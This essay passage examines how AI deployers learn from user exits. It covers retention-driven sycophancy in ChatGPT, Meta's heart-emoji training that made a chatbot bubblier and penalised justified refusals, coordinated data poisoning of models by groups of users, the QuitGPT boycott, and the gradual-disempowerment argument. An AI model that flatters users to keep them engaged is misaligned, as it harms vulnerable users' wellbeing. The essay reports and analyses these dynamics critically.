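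Retention had wrongly suggested that the update was an improvement, but complaints led OpenAI to correct part of the mistake. Vocal users objected at once, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also came to regard as too sycophantic.

High retention can coincide with serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Some of these people had been using it for hours every day. In an earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or distressed people use it more, but even then a company can't take heavy use as a sign that people are doing well.

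Meta has come closer to training for retention. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's reply as a signal, because it was plentiful enough to train on and linked to people coming back. A user whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. If the chance of staying was otherwise 50%, it would be about 52% for that user.

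They then trained versions of the chatbot to earn more hearts. The version with the strongest incentive received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but it scored lower for helpfulness and safety, and its tone became bubblier. Too much of this training produced a model that kept ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" The model that predicted hearts also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request.

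*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* warns that companies could drift into the same result just by comparing versions on live users. It adds that these tests have probably had little influence so far, because each one gives only a yes or no on a proposed update, whereas Meta trained its predictor on a million examples. That is a good reason to think the effect has been small, though the April update shows that a single choice between versions can matter.

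In job matching, retention metrics can record a success as a failure. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an experiment in which a recruitment platform ranked users higher if they were at risk of leaving. The experiment counted previously active users as lost if they didn't return during the four-week test, which would include anyone who stayed away because they had found a job.

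### Subscribers, couriers and applicants

Paying users can at least switch providers, and many do. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises a study of American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The study estimated that the companies keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year, and that switching increases around major model releases. The card records don't show why customers left, but the companies have a clear financial reason to find out.

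People subject to AI decisions often have no payment to withhold. When a job applicant abandons an application because software will score it, the vendor still has its customer, the employer. The employer may not mind if it has plenty of other applicants.

Platform workers are in between, because a platform needs couriers but can usually replace any one of them. For *Silenced by design*, Erbil and Özbilgin interviewed 41 gig workers in Turkey, where youth unemployment was above 20% in 2023 and unions are weak. Workers couldn't easily leave, and the apps turned their complaints into more data for the system to process. Many believed the ratings were objective and blamed themselves for bad ones. Workers discussed their problems in private WhatsApp groups, so a platform that looked only at resignations and formal complaints would have missed much of their discontent.

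### Leaving together

People who have little influence alone may have more if they act at the same time. Even then, leaving isn't always their most effective option. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups whose members stay on a platform and change their data in a coordinated way.

Suppose a platform trains a model on 100,000 freelancers' profiles to recognise their skills. If 1,000 freelancers delete their profiles, the model will hardly change. Suppose they all add the same unusual phrase instead, and only one in 1,000 of the other profiles contains it. The phrase will then appear in 1,099 profiles, 91% of them from the group, and the model will tend to link it with whatever skill those profiles claim. In experiments with tens of thousands of real CVs, very small groups could steer a language model with this tactic. It works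 only if the platform trains on the data without filtering out the phrase. A group could also use it to deceive.

Drivers have used short, coordinated exits to raise their pay. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps together for a minute or two. The software detected a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers logged back in to accept the higher-priced rides. The drivers earned more that evening and passengers paid more, but the pricing rule stayed the same.

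Couriers for DoorDash, an American delivery company, ran a longer campaign called #DeclineNow, in which they refused low-paid orders so that the app would offer them again for more money. Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) modelled the campaign mathematically and found that couriers gain on average. But if there are many more couriers than orders, those who decline lose work to those who don't, so each courier has a reason to leave the refusing to others.

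The largest recent test of coordinated exit by users is QuitGPT, a campaign to leave ChatGPT. It gained momentum at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for the US military's classified networks after its rival Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. By 2 March the organisers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, which included cancelling, sharing a message or signing up on the website (Farrant, 2026). The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* gives a later total that also mixes pledges and shares with app data, so neither figure shows how many people left.

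App data are better evidence of a real reaction. According to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), American uninstalls of ChatGPT on 28 February were 295% higher than the day before. ChatGPT downloads fell by 13%, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51%. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) reports that Claude then overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store.

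It is harder to tell how long the effect lasted. The retention rates that Nordqvist reports imply that between 6% and 13% of paying customers leave in an ordinary month, assuming a steady pace, so a boycott's effect is hard to separate from normal turnover. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that Claude's paying American customers increased by about 75% between January and June, but the rise had begun before the boycott, and new models probably contributed. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that the campaign was still active in June.

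In early March Altman said that OpenAI would amend the contract to rule out using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, although the military deal still went ahead. The boycott may have contributed to the amendment, but so may criticism from OpenAI's staff and the press, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered. The campaign shows that users can leave on behalf of decision subjects. People whom a military system might target or watch have no subscription to cancel, so any commercial pressure must come from others.

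Users can also organise to keep a system. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less inclined to flatter, and people who missed the old model protested under the name Keep4o. The company soon restored it for paying subscribers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) argues that such updates affect users unevenly, and that users' experience is important evidence of what a change has done. That is true, but some of these users may have valued the behaviour that was harming others, so a designer has to learn why people object as well as how many do.

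### Institutions that need people less

The threat to leave works because someone would lose if the person left. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could remove this source of influence across society. Companies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do more of this work at lower cost, competition will push institutions to rely on people less, and they will have less reason to respond to them.

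If replacing Dana, the warehouse worker whose scanner broke, would cost €8,000 in recruitment and training, her employer has a reason to spend up to that amount on keeping her. If a robot could take over her work for €500, it is no longer worth spending €1,000 to resolve her complaint.

In the paper, these losses of influence reinforce each other. For example, companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to shape laws, and a government that collects its taxes from automated companies has less to fear from its citizens. People could eventually lose control of their future permanently, even if no AI system seizes power and no one plans it.

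Part of this is already familiar from welfare agencies, which save money when claimants give up. Robodebt continued for years after tribunals began rejecting its method. But Robodebt also supports an objection to the argument, because the people it harmed had almost no economic power over the agency and still eventually won, through courts, journalists and a public inquiry. Many countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. Dependence on people's labour is evidently only one reason institutions respond to them.

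Kulveit and colleagues could answer that courts and elections have always operated in societies that needed most of their citizens, so nobody knows how well they would work in a society that didn't. States that live on oil revenue are a discouraging precedent, since many of them don't respond to their people, though Norway does.

AI might also strengthen people's influence. A cheap assistant that reads contracts, drafts appeals and compares politicians' promises with their votes would make voice easier, and people who own shares in automated companies would keep some economic power. Whether this is enough depends on who controls the assistants and who owns the shares. The argument that automation makes institutions less responsive relies on a series of plausible steps and doesn't specify how fast responsiveness should decline, so it would be hard to disprove. Still, a deployer or regulator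 can test a small part of it by checking whether complaints get slower answers and fewer corrections as an institution automates.

### What to measure

A deployer that wants to learn from exits needs four kinds of evidence, because each would mislead on its own.

| Evidence | How to collect it | What it misses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for leaving or opting out | One short question at the exit, plus calls to a random sample of those who don't answer | People who can't leave |
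| Exits by group | The share of each group's members who leave, including unfinished applications | Harm to people who stay |
| Reversals | The cause of each corrected decision, and a search for others with the same fault | People who never appeal |
| Random audits of those who stay | A fresh human decision on a random sample of cases | Why people left |

The question about reasons should separate people who no longer need the service from those who thought a decision was wrong, disliked dealing with software or couldn't get through. Otherwise families who lose benefits over missing paperwork, as many did in Indiana, will look like families who no longer need help. The follow-up calls to people who don't respond matter because angry people are more likely to respond. Suppose 1,000 people leave and 200 respond, half of whom report a mistake. If calls to a sample of the other 800 suggest that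 20% had the same problem, the estimate for everyone who left is 26%.

Rates by group should track the same people over time, because newcomers can hide the losses, as they did in the speech example. The groups should be based on legally protected characteristics and also on traits that might cause the software to fail, such as short credit histories, foreign records or irregular earnings. If people are reluctant to give a deployer sensitive information, an outside body could hold it and report only the rates.

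The random audit is the most important of the four, and probably the one deployers are most likely to skip. Suppose an agency corrects 400 decisions on appeal in a year in which 100,000 other people neither leave nor complain. Reviewers take a random 500 of those 100,000 cases, decide them without seeing the original result, and find that 30 of the original decisions were wrong. That is 6%, which implies about 6,000 wrong decisions among the 100,000, with a margin of error of roughly 2,000. Appeals would have found only about one mistake in 16. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have only about ten cases in such a sample, so the agency should draw an extra 200 or so from any small group it is worried about.

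Someone other than the system's managers should choose the audit sample and publish the results, because an organisation that is comfortable without its critics has little reason to look for more. The deployer should also commit in advance to acting on the findings. For instance, it might stop automated refusals for any group whose error rate is twice the average, and restart them only after a new audit. It should repeat the audit after every retraining, because the new training data may include fewer members of a group the model previously served well.
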